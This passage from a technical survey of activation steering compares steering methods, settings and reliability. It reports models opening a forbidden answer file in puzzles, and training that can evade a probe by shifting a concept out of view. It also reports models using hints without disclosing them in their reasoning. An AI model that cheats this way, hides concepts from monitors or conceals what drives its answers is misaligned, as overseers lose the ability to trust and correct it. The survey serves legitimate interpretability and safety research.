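| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Vector trained only to produce the concept | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

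Prompting was no better than LoReFT in the smaller model but clearly better in the larger one. The larger model presumably follows instructions better, while the fixed directions worked no better in it. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives no reason to expect steering to match prompting in even larger models.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Choosing an autoencoder feature by using labelled texts, rather than by the feature's own label, raised the detection score from 0.70 to 0.92 but did not improve steering. These results cover hundreds of concepts and show the same limitation as truth directions, which is that a method can predict a concept well without being good at producing it.

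### Training a better direction

ReFT, short for representation fine-tuning, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small edit to its activations. The low-rank version, LoReFT, computes

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

where the few rows of $R$ are directions in the activation. The edit replaces the activation's values along those directions with new ones, $Wh + b$, and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ until the model is likely to write the example answers. Unlike a fixed vector, the edit can depend on what the activation already contains.

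ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, is simpler. It learns a single direction, trained both to detect the concept in a text and to make the model more likely to write that text when the direction is added. The steering test adds a multiple of this direction, just as it does with a difference of averages. The rise from 0.24 to 0.54 therefore comes entirely from a better choice of direction, which is encouraging for steering with single vectors.

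Training alone is not enough. The vector in the last row of the table was trained on the same kind of answers but scored almost zero. This may be partly because training added the vector without rescaling it, while the test multiplied it by a range of other strengths.

### Better features and newer reruns

Arad and colleagues argue that autoencoders did badly because Wu and colleagues had included many input features. They repeated the test on the nine-billion-parameter model and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. They claim a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their results with the lower scores in the original study. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31.

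The filtered features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and came close to it at layer 20, though prompting still scored about twice as high. The comparison favors the filtered features because their averages leave out the concepts whose features failed, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. The filter discards weak features without finding replacements, and in a sample from all layers of Gemma 2, even a cut-off of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. An operator who needs one of the discarded concepts has to use another method.

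Jørgensen and Hansen reran the benchmark in May 2026 with better labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it. When they kept only the best matches and used a separate strength for each feature, scores on several forums reached about the level of the original LoRA result. Randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as before. Dropping the output score from the procedure made little difference, so accurate labels may matter as much as the filter that Arad and colleagues propose.

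This rerun also kept only the features that were easiest to match. Its topics were simpler, which helped prompting too, and prompting remained ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

Two other studies try to make feature selection more efficient. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best strategy. An autoencoder can split one concept across several features, so the study suggests adding those whose directions are similar to a probe's. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used how closely other features' directions surround a feature to predict how much steering it needs, without running the model. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.61 to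 0.82, which is good enough to shorten a search but not to replace testing.

### What inserting a concept measures

This benchmark measures control over topics, so its ranking may not carry over to factuality or calibration. For example, raising a "Canberra" feature until every recipe the model writes mentions Canberra would earn a high score, but it would not help the model answer questions about capitals.

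Many of its concepts are also close to single words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels often miss more abstract ideas, and a classifier that only counted words detected the concepts with an AUROC of 0.91. Such concepts are easy to name in a prompt, and chat models are trained extensively to follow prompts. Steering could be better suited to properties that are hard to put into words.

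The judge also adds some uncertainty. Jørgensen and Hansen found responses that clearly matched the intended topic but received 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than a judge model, with no clear sign that either favored one method. Such errors could shift the scores, but they would have to affect the methods very unequally to erase prompting's large lead in the nine-billion-parameter model.

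Prompting also did better than inference-time intervention (ITI) when there was little data, and better than steering vectors at controlling format, but using the vector together with the prompt sometimes improved results further. The benchmark ranks each method on its own, so it doesn't show how much steering can add to a good prompt.

### Choosing a method

The methods also differ in what they demand from an operator.

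| Method | Data | Access | Extra work per request | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None, or a few examples | Text only | A longer input | Leave it out |
| Contrast vector | Labelled pairs of texts | Activations | One addition per token at each edited layer | Switch it off for any request |
| Autoencoder feature | No labels, but a trained autoencoder | Activations | One addition, plus reading the feature when clamping | Switch it off for any request |
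| ReFT | Example answers | Gradients for training, then activations | A small calculation per token | Switch it off for any request |
| Full fine-tuning | Example answers | All weights, and memory to train them | None | Restore the old weights |

A prompt is the sensible starting point because it is cheap, works with closed models and did best in the comparison. If it fails, an operator with access to the model can add a contrast vector, which takes little data and almost no computation. ReFT makes more sense when the vector is too weak and there are good example answers. The data can be cheap to generate, at less than $0.00006 per example in the benchmark, or under a cent for 144 examples.

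Full fine-tuning suits a permanent change, such as teaching the model a fact it lacks. Editing autoencoder features is most attractive when a trained autoencoder is already available and the operator wants to try many concepts without collecting data for each one.

### Turning internal signals into training rewards

Goodfire uses a model's internal signals to change its weights during training. An early version, described in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reward a model for hallucinating less. The company reports that hallucinations fell without side effects and that the probes still worked as monitors afterward.

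In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, presented a broader framework. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ measures failure at the task, $\omega$ measures how far the model violates a rule about a concept, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rule. Some rules limit what the model expresses. If a cheating answer earns a reward of 1 but a probe for cheating gives it a score of 0.8, a penalty weight of 2 brings its total to −0.6, removing the incentive to cheat. Rules can also limit which concepts the model relies on. For example, a model may recognise that a user believes Sydney is the capital, but that belief should not change its preference between answers. To enforce this, training penalises the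 effect of the concept's direction on the preference.

The second kind of rule reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while preserving general ability, using the same preference data as before. Booth's TIME report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, gives results for the first kind. Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles with a file of answers and told them not to open it. Models opened the file almost every time after ordinary training, but almost never after training with the penalty. On later chess problems, models trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those trained with it on mathematics. Booth notes that the tested models were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, and that Goodfire rents out interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

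The main danger is that training changes the probe's score without changing the model's behaviour. If gradients flow through the score, the model can lower the penalty by moving the concept to a direction the probe doesn't detect. With those gradients blocked, training only pushes the model to write different answers. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe then stayed largely reliable, and that when it failed, a newly fitted linear probe could still recover the concept in most settings.

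A probe that accurately detects correct answers can still work badly as a training reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe identified the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but when they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

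## Setting where, when and how strongly to intervene

After finding a direction, an operator still has to decide where in the model to apply it, at which tokens, how strongly, in what mathematical form and for which requests. These settings can matter as much as the direction itself, because a direction that raises a truthfulness score at one setting can ruin the model's arithmetic at another.

### Layers, heads and single numbers

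The simplest way to choose a layer is to try them all. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for contrastive activation addition (Panickssery et al.), using four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each of seven behaviours, Raj added and subtracted the steering vector at every layer, found the layer where the two results differed most, and then tried nine strengths there and at neighbouring layers. The best layers were 11 to 16 in the two Llama models and Mistral, which each have 32 layers, but 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5, which has 28. A layer number that works in one model may therefore be a poor choice in another.

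Editing selected attention heads disturbs less of the model than editing the whole residual stream. ITI picks its heads with linear probes, which can miss a signal that is spread across a head's output in a more complicated way. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, replaced the probe with a small autoencoder for each head. It compresses the head's output into a short sequence of codes from a learned list, and its training pulls the codes for true and false answers apart. They then trained two small sequence models, one on the codes from true answers and one on the codes from false answers, and scored each new answer $x$ by

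$$r(x) = \log p_{\text{true}}(x) - \log p_{\text{false}}(x)$$

A head's relevance is the AUROC of this score on validation answers. The software steers the most relevant heads and scales each push in proportion to the head's relevance, so a head at 0.6 gets three quarters of the push given to a head at 0.8.

Zhan and colleagues report that REAL improves truthfulness over ITI by a relative 20% on average, and by up to 81.5%. The largest gain is mostly due to ITI having lowered the model's score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked the best answer first on 40.2% of TruthfulQA questions without steering, 24.5% with ITI and 44.4% with REAL. ITI did worse than no steering in four of the seven models compared, perhaps because the newer models let several heads share keys and values. REAL gained between 3 and 12 points over no steering, which is still a good result for a change in where and how strongly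 to steer.

The usual choice of 48 heads is not always the best. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scored 28.5% without steering, REAL reached 37.4% with 10 heads, 40.7% with 30, 37.0% with 48 and 29.7% with 200. Scoring each head takes about 50 seconds of training, so scoring all 1,024 would take about 14 hours in sequence, but it can be done in parallel.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, steered individual numbers within an activation. Steering one whole head of Llama-2-7B-Chat with ITI raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 71.6%, while steering only one of the head's 128 numbers raised it to 74.5%. Steering other numbers in the same head made the model worse. The 74.5% came from the best of the 32 numbers they tried, so part of its lead may be luck, but the spread in results suggests that steering a whole head mixes useful and harmful changes.

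Their method compares matched pairs of good and bad answers and counts how often each number is higher for the good one. It picks at most 100 of the most consistent numbers and changes each by

$$x_i' = x_i + \gamma_i x_i$$

where $\gamma_i$ is larger for more consistent numbers. Scaling suits inputs of different sizes, but it has a drawback. If good answers have higher values and $\gamma_i$ is 0.5, an activation of 0.4 rises to 0.6 as intended, while one of −0.4 falls to −0.6, further from the good answers.

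### Which tokens, and what the cache keeps

Suppose the software edits the residual stream just after layer 12 at "is", the last token of the prompt about Australia's capital. Layers 13 and above compute with the edited vector, which changes both the prediction of the next word and the keys and values those layers store for "is". When the software appends "Canberra", the new token starts from its own unedited embedding, but its attention heads in layers 13 and above can still read the altered keys and values. The edit therefore continues to affect later tokens, although its influence may fade as the text grows. An edit after the last layer changes no stored keys or values, so it affects later text only through the token it helped to choose.

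Huang distinguishes between editing the last prompt token, every prompt token and each generated token. For a one-word answer, editing the last prompt token is often enough. Editing every prompt token changes what the model stores about the whole question, including any document in it. The software makes these edits only once, but they may distort facts needed for the answer. Editing each generated token maintains a tone or persona through a long answer but requires an addition at every step.

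Repeated edits can also build up. Each new token reads the altered keys and values of earlier tokens and then gets a push of its own. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, call the result "oversteering". They avoid it by editing the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt:

$$K' = K + c_k S_k, \qquad V' = V + c_v S_v$$

Here $K$ and $V$ are the stored key and value at one token, $S_k$ and $S_v$ are average differences between contrasting prompts, and $c_k$ and $c_v$ set the strengths. Stored entries don't pass through any more layers, so an edit at one layer can't enlarge the edit at the next.

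Belitsky and colleagues used this to make models reason step by step. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy on science questions from 83.1% to 85.6% but lowered it on school mathematics from 76.3% to 75.8%. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning reached 85.0% on science and 77.6% on mathematics, so the method's main advantage is that it needs no further edits while the model writes.

Keys are riskier to edit than values. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that arithmetic on both cut the coherence of the text to 27%. The model rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position in the text, so adding keys from different positions gives a meaningless mixture. Editing only the values avoided this, and editing them in just the middle third of the layers had the full steering effect. Belitsky and colleagues did edit keys, but only at one token, which they chose to match the position the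 vector came from.

### Strength and the loss budget

A strength of 2 means little without the size of the activation it changes. The residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so the same vector has less relative effect later in the network. Raj measures relative strength as

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,m_\ell}{r_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the length of the steering vector at layer $\ell$ and $r_\ell$ is the typical length of the residual stream there. A vector of length 4 at strength 1.5 has an $\eta$ of 0.15 in a residual stream of length 40, but only 0.06 in one of length 100.

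An operator can choose the strength by trying several values and measuring both the target behaviour and a capability that should stay intact. The invented sweep below uses 1,500 mathematics questions to test capability. The last column gives the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in mathematics accuracy, in percentage points.

| Strength | Target score | Mathematics accuracy | Change | Lower bound |
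|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70.0% | – | – |
| 4 | 54% | 69.8% | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| 8 | 58% | 68.9% | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| 12 | 60% | 67.7% | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| 16 | 62% | 63.5% | −6.5 | −8.3 |
| 20 | 57% | 51.0% | −19.0 | −21.4 |

Strength 16 gives the best target score but lowers mathematics accuracy by 6.5 points. If the operator can accept a loss of up to 3 points, strength 12 looks acceptable on the average change, but the true loss could well exceed 3 points. Strength 8 is the best setting for which the lower bound on the change in accuracy stays within that limit. Testing four times as many questions would roughly halve the uncertainty, which might just be enough to bring strength 12 within the limit.

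Raj applied this rule with three capability tests at once, covering academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. A strength $\alpha$ is acceptable if the lower bound on the worst of the three changes stays within the budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_k \, \text{LCB}_{95}\bigl[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\bigr] \geq -\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy on test $k$ and LCB₉₅ is its lower 95% confidence bound. Among the acceptable strengths, the rule picks the one with the largest behavioural effect. Raj then fixed every setting and tested it on new questions. A setting survived if the behaviour still moved in the intended direction and all three capabilities stayed within the budget. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 combinations.

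| Budget | Combinations with any steering | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The behavioural effects carried over to new questions. The probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones, while random vectors of the same length barely raised it. Most failures at the 1-point budget came from the capability tests.

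Raj acknowledges that the strictest budget is sensitive to sampling error. If steering corrects 2% of 1,500 answers and makes another 2% wrong, the true loss is zero, but the lower bound is about −1.0 points. A 1-point budget therefore needs a much larger test set, or it will often reject harmless settings.

A budget also protects only the capabilities it measures. School mathematics was not among the three tests, and accuracy on it fell by 10 points on average with the settings chosen for the 3-point budget. That estimate is rough because it is based on 64 questions, but an operator whose users need arithmetic should include a test of it in the budget.

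### Five ways to change an activation

Fixed addition, $h' = h + \alpha d$, preserves the differences between activations, since all of them shift together, but changes their lengths. Projection instead removes whatever an activation contains along a direction $\hat d$ of length 1:

$$h' = h - (\hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d$$

Projection leaves everything perpendicular to $\hat d$ unchanged. It has no strength to tune, and it can remove a trait but not produce its opposite.

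Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations. They choose a plane with two perpendicular axes, $b_1$ along the behaviour's direction and $b_2$ along the main way this direction varies between layers. They then turn the part of the activation in that plane, $h_P$, to a chosen angle $\theta$:

$$h' = h - h_P + |h_P|\,(b_1\cos\theta + b_2\sin\theta)$$

If $h_P$ has coordinates (3, 4), its length is 5, so an angle of 0° changes it to (5, 0) and 90° to (0, 5). The operation preserves the activation's length and everything outside the plane, but it discards the original angle and any information the model kept there. Vu and Nguyen argue for rotation partly because today's models rescale each activation before the next block uses it, which makes direction more important than length. In their experiments on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, changing the angle gradually shifted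 answers between refusing and complying, but they did not use it to correct facts. *Selective Steering* (2026) applies the rotation only at the layers that best separate the behaviours.

None of these operations prevents steering from disrupting attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering applied to queries, the vectors that attention heads compare with stored keys. Adding $\lambda r$ to a query changes the attention score of token $j$ by an amount proportional to $r \cdot k_j$, where $k_j$ is that token's key. If every score changes equally, the attention weights stay the same. Otherwise, the head may give less weight to a token needed for the answer.

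Their method, SKOP, finds the few tokens that receive 80% of a head's attention on ordinary tasks and collects the main directions $U$ in which their keys differ from the other tokens' keys. It then removes those directions from the steering vector:

$$q' = q + \lambda\,(I - UU^{\top})\,r$$

Suppose the key for "Canberra" in a supplied document is (2, 1) and the key for a filler word is (0, 1). A steering vector of (−1, 1) would lower the score of "Canberra" by 2 relative to the filler. The keys differ only in the first number, so SKOP reduces the vector to (0, 1), which raises both scores equally. SKOP approximately preserves the balance of attention between important and unimportant tokens, while attention can still shift within each group. Luo and colleagues don't correct for all variation between keys, because doing so also removed most of the steering effect. They apply the correction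 only to the 20% of heads most at risk, because the harmful shifts in attention are concentrated in a small minority.

The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1-8B. The TruthfulQA figure is the joint score, and the other two are averages over four steering tasks.

| Method | TruthfulQA | School mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
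| ITI | 66.8 | 20.6 | 29.1 |
| Angular Steering | 56.9 | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

SKOP kept almost all of the steering effect and most of the model's math performance. Luo and colleagues steered every layer, and every head for ITI, and chose each strength by its target score alone, which makes the other methods look worse than they need to. An operator who limited the acceptable loss in performance would have rejected most of these settings. SKOP also did less damage than query steering on long prompts. At 16,000 tokens, the model found a hidden fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

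Learned flows replace the single push with several small ones, each computed from the result of the last. In *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), Jin, Deng and colleagues trained a network $v$ that takes the current activation, the time $t_k$ and a written description $c$ of the desired concept:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v(h_k, t_k, c)$$

The software repeats this for $N = 3$ steps, and the total time $T$ sets the strength. If $v$ always returned the same vector, the result would be fixed addition with strength $T$. The network has to learn from example answers which changes keep the text fluent and on task, because nothing in the formula ensures this.

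Jin and colleagues say their method is the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench, the benchmark for inserting concepts. An earlier method, HyperSteer, had slightly outscored prompting, but only on concepts it was trained on. On concepts absent from training, the new method scored 1.015 against 0.762 for prompting in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 1.113 against 1.091 in the nine-billion-parameter version, though the second lead is probably within noise. The method also takes far more preparation than a contrast vector, with about 16,000 training concepts and an added network of 98 million or 255 million parameters. Part of the earlier gap came from using one fixed push, since a single-step version of the method scored only 0.837 on the smaller model.

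### Gates and the cost of a wrong decision

A gate lets the software leave most requests alone. Activation capping works partly like one, since it edits only activations below a minimum. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a gate because ordinary steering toward refusal made models refuse every instruction. It uses one vector $c$ to detect a condition, such as a harmful request, and another, $v$, to produce the refusal:

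$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h_{\text{prompt}}, c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The software checks the gate's condition once, while it processes the prompt, and adds $v$ at every later step if the condition is met. A wrong decision affects the whole answer. To reproduce the method, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) searches over layers and thresholds for the gate that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts, as measured by F1.

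That score can be misleading if harmful requests are rare in practice. Suppose a gate opens for 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.95 on a test set with equal numbers of each. Among 10,000 real requests of which 100 are harmful, the gate catches 95 of the harmful ones but also refuses 495 harmless ones. The operator should set the threshold based on the expected mix of requests and the harm done by each kind of mistake.

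For factuality, a gate can turn a harmful intervention into a useful one. If it opens for a share $t$ of the answers that would be wrong and a share $f$ of those that would be right, and the repair and harm rates stay the same among them, then

$$\text{net gain} = (1-a)\,t \times \text{repair rate} - a\,f \times \text{harm rate}$$

where $a$ is accuracy before steering. In the earlier example with 90% accuracy, a 20% repair rate and a 5% harm rate, steering every answer lost 2.5 points. A gate that opens for 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones gives a gain of 0.5 points instead. The net gain is small because even a fairly good gate opens for more right answers than wrong ones when errors are rare.

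In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the conditional method raised the TruthfulQA score from 46.1% to 58.2% but lowered mathematics accuracy from 75.2% to 41.8%. The gate evidently did not prevent the edit from affecting ordinary problems, though a different threshold might have.

A gate can also be gradual. *GAPS* (2026) describes methods that multiply the push by a probe's output between 0 and 1, so doubtful cases get a weaker push. Its own method adds a gate for each number in the activation. It edits a number only if, in the examples, that number separates wanted from unwanted behaviour, and if the current value is more typical of unwanted behaviour.

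### Signs of a bad setting

Some bad settings are obvious from the text because the model may repeat itself or never finish. In Raj's free-text tests, 12 of 288 sets of answers included one that was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, although the settings had passed the 3-point budget on multiple-choice questions. Vu and Nguyen found that ungated rotation made a three-billion-parameter Qwen model refuse English prompts in Chinese.

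Output that drifts off topic can mean that the steering is so strong that the model no longer responds to the prompt. Feng and colleagues multiplied single numbers in an activation by larger and larger factors and found that, for each number, the output approached a fixed set of tokens. A model steered this way might write about Canberra whatever the user asked. A less visible sign is output that wrongly describes information in the prompt as missing. With one of Luo and colleagues' steering vectors, a model wrote that a mathematics problem did not give the cost of a pizza, although it did.

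Blanket refusal is easy to miss if the test contains only questions the model should decline, so the operator should also count refusals on ordinary questions.

Testing a vector by both adding and subtracting it can reveal a gain that exists only on the tuning set. Raj's vectors for the tendency to invent facts worked in both directions on multiple-choice questions. In free text, a judge model rated invention at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. A vector that makes the problem worse in both directions is probably disrupting the model more than controlling the trait.

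## How reliable the effects are across inputs, models and other behaviours

A vector can raise the average score while making the model worse on many individual questions. Suppose a vector is meant to make a model correct mistaken users, such as one who insists that Sydney is Australia's capital. On 67 of 100 questions, it raises the logit of the correcting answer by 1.5 relative to the agreeing answer. On the other 33, it lowers that relative logit by 0.6, which shifts the model towards agreeing with the mistake. The average change is still +0.81.

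### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this variation for contrastive activation addition. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about personality traits and attitudes, and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Their measure of a model's leaning is

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

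where $y^+$ is the option that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ the one that does not. They computed $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability, and a negative slope means that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely. In several of the sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

Some of this variation came from the answer labels rather than the behaviour. Tan and colleagues assigned the labels "A" and "B" at random, which should have kept the vector from favouring either letter, but steering worked better when the wanted answer was B in a set about corrigibility and when it was A in a set about self-awareness. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter doesn't remove this bias, because that preference affects where $m$ starts, not how far the vector moves it. In other sets, the labels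 explained little, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

Steering can change $m$ without changing the model's answer. If $m$ falls from 3 to 2, it has moved the wrong way, but the model still picks the same option. A rise from −3 to −2 also leaves the answer unchanged, though it counts as a steering effect. The share of questions with a negative slope therefore does not measure how often steering makes the model answer wrongly, and a positive average slope does not show how many answers changed.

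Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vector. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 similar question sets, using 250 training and 500 test questions from each. Steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets.

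Braun and colleagues found that sets whose training pairs agreed with each other had larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and two training pairs gave the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The steering vector is their average, (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. Differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2) give the same vector, but the similarity is only 0.45, so the vector describes both pairs poorly. Both results also held for sets in which the activations for the two kinds of answer hardly overlapped along the vector.

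### Predicting success before steering

These measures need only the training activations, so a researcher could use them to reject a vector before testing it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared four of them on 38 question sets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They used six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

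$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and each trace is the total variance of the activations for one kind of answer. If the two averages are 2 apart and each group has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25.

The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounted for somewhat more than half of the variation. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models and stayed at 0.74 after the researchers controlled for layer or for dataset. Part of this correlation may follow from the definitions, because a longer vector raises the ratio and also pushes harder at a given strength, unless the researcher first scales all vectors to the same length. But the agreement measure, which ignores length, correlated with steerability almost as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. This independently supports the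 finding by Braun and colleagues, who tested only one model.

The two teams explain the result differently. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis that expands on the 2025 paper, Braun argues that a straight line is often a bad approximation of how a model represents a behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that the right direction may exist but that the difference of averages fails to recover it. They simulated activations using one known direction plus random combinations of others. The difference of averages recovered the known direction better when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

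The simulation assumes that a correct direction exists, so it can't test Braun's explanation. The difference between the two explanations matters in practice because better examples could fix a badly estimated direction but not a behaviour that no single direction can produce. In the 2025 paper, Braun and colleagues got nearly the same vector from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples, with similarities above 0.99. This means that a shortage of examples can't be the main problem at that size, although the examples could still share a misleading feature.

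*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses another predictor, a score for how closely a concept's activations line up with the directions that the model uses to produce its output. Across 24 groups of concepts, steering tended to raise the probability of one chosen token more when the score was higher. Scores from a Gemma model also predicted the effects in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters (rank correlation 0.85) and a Llama model with eight billion (0.88). As in AxBench, a vector does well on this test if it produces the same output everywhere, so the score is weak evidence of whether steering helps a model recall the right name.

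An operator also can't use a prediction for a whole dataset to identify which questions will move the wrong way. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to predict whether a particular steering attempt will succeed before the model has generated the full answer.

### Changed prompts and written answers

Operators rarely use a vector on the same kind of prompt they built it from. Tan and colleagues tested whether vectors still work when the prompt changes. They built vectors from plain prompts and applied them after adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They also built vectors under one system prompt, the operator's standing instruction to the model, and applied them when the user asked for the opposite. Vectors that worked on their original prompts usually still worked on the changed ones, but less well on average, and for several behaviours they failed.

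Steering vectors transferred best between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is a problem for operators who want to change the model's behaviour. For example, a vector against sycophancy is most useful when a user pressures the model, which is when the model's behaviour differs most from its behaviour on a neutral question.

The language and course of a conversation can also change a model's starting point, as the experiments on the Assistant Axis showed.

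Tan, Braun and Bhattarai each scored a choice between two options, which is an easier test than writing an answer. Both ITI and Raj's vectors for inventing facts did worse when models wrote their own answers. Braun says that, in general, methods that do well on multiple choice and simplified tasks show clear limits in more thorough evaluations.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested transfer on text that models wrote themselves. They gave each question a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. For example, a model might choose Sydney because the professor did, but justify the choice only by the city's size. They call reasoning "faithful" if it mentions the hint, not if it agrees with a supplied document.

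Steering reliably increased such mentions in only one of three models, Gemma 3 12B, and the size of the increase depended on the questions. With the professor's hint, mentions rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, by 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles, and by 6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the cases with smaller gains, steering added mentions to some answers but removed them from others. Nguyen and colleagues compared each steered answer with its unsteered version, and the table gives the percentages for Gemma 3 12B on GPQA.

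| Hint | Began to mention it | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 22 | 16 | +6 |
| Answer in the page's metadata | 19 | 15 | +4 |
| Hint about the grading | 15 | 15 | +1 |
| Improperly obtained tip | 28 | 9 | +18 |

Rounding accounts for the small mismatches. Counting only the first column would make the vector look useful for every hint. Occhipinti and colleagues had earlier reported that steering repaired up to 46% of unfaithful reasoning, with side effects below 5%. That repair rate covers only reasoning that was originally unfaithful, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

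Where steering worked, it hardly mattered how the researchers had built the vector. Four methods gave gains of 24 to 28 points on MMLU, including one whose training target mentioned no particular hint. When they applied a vector from one dataset to another, its effect closely followed how well the new dataset's own vector worked on it (a correlation of 0.97). The effect was almost unrelated to how well the vector had worked on its original dataset (0.22), so testing a vector there is a poor guide to how it will do on other datasets. Tan and colleagues had similarly concluded that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model.

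On MMLU, steering only raised the share of answers that followed the hint from 32% to 35%, so it does not seem to have simply made the model pay more attention to the hint. Among the answers that followed the hint, the share that failed to mention it fell from 31% to 5%. Undisclosed use of the hint therefore fell from about 10% of all answers to 2%. This setting also had the largest loss of accuracy, at 7 points.

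One language model made all the judgments behind these results, and nobody checked its judgments against human ratings. A different layer was also chosen for each combination of dataset and hint, so the differences between datasets may partly be differences between layers. On GPQA, steering effects were unrelated to how accurately a probe could predict mentions of the hint. That seems to contradict the finding that separation predicts steerability, but four hints with similar probe scores are too few to settle it.

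### Related behaviours and adversarial inputs

Even a vector that works on every input may change behaviour it was supposed to leave alone. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviours closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it keeps those related behaviours when the inputs change, including when someone writes them to mislead the model. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included some test of general specificity, two included a test of control specificity, and none tested robust specificity.

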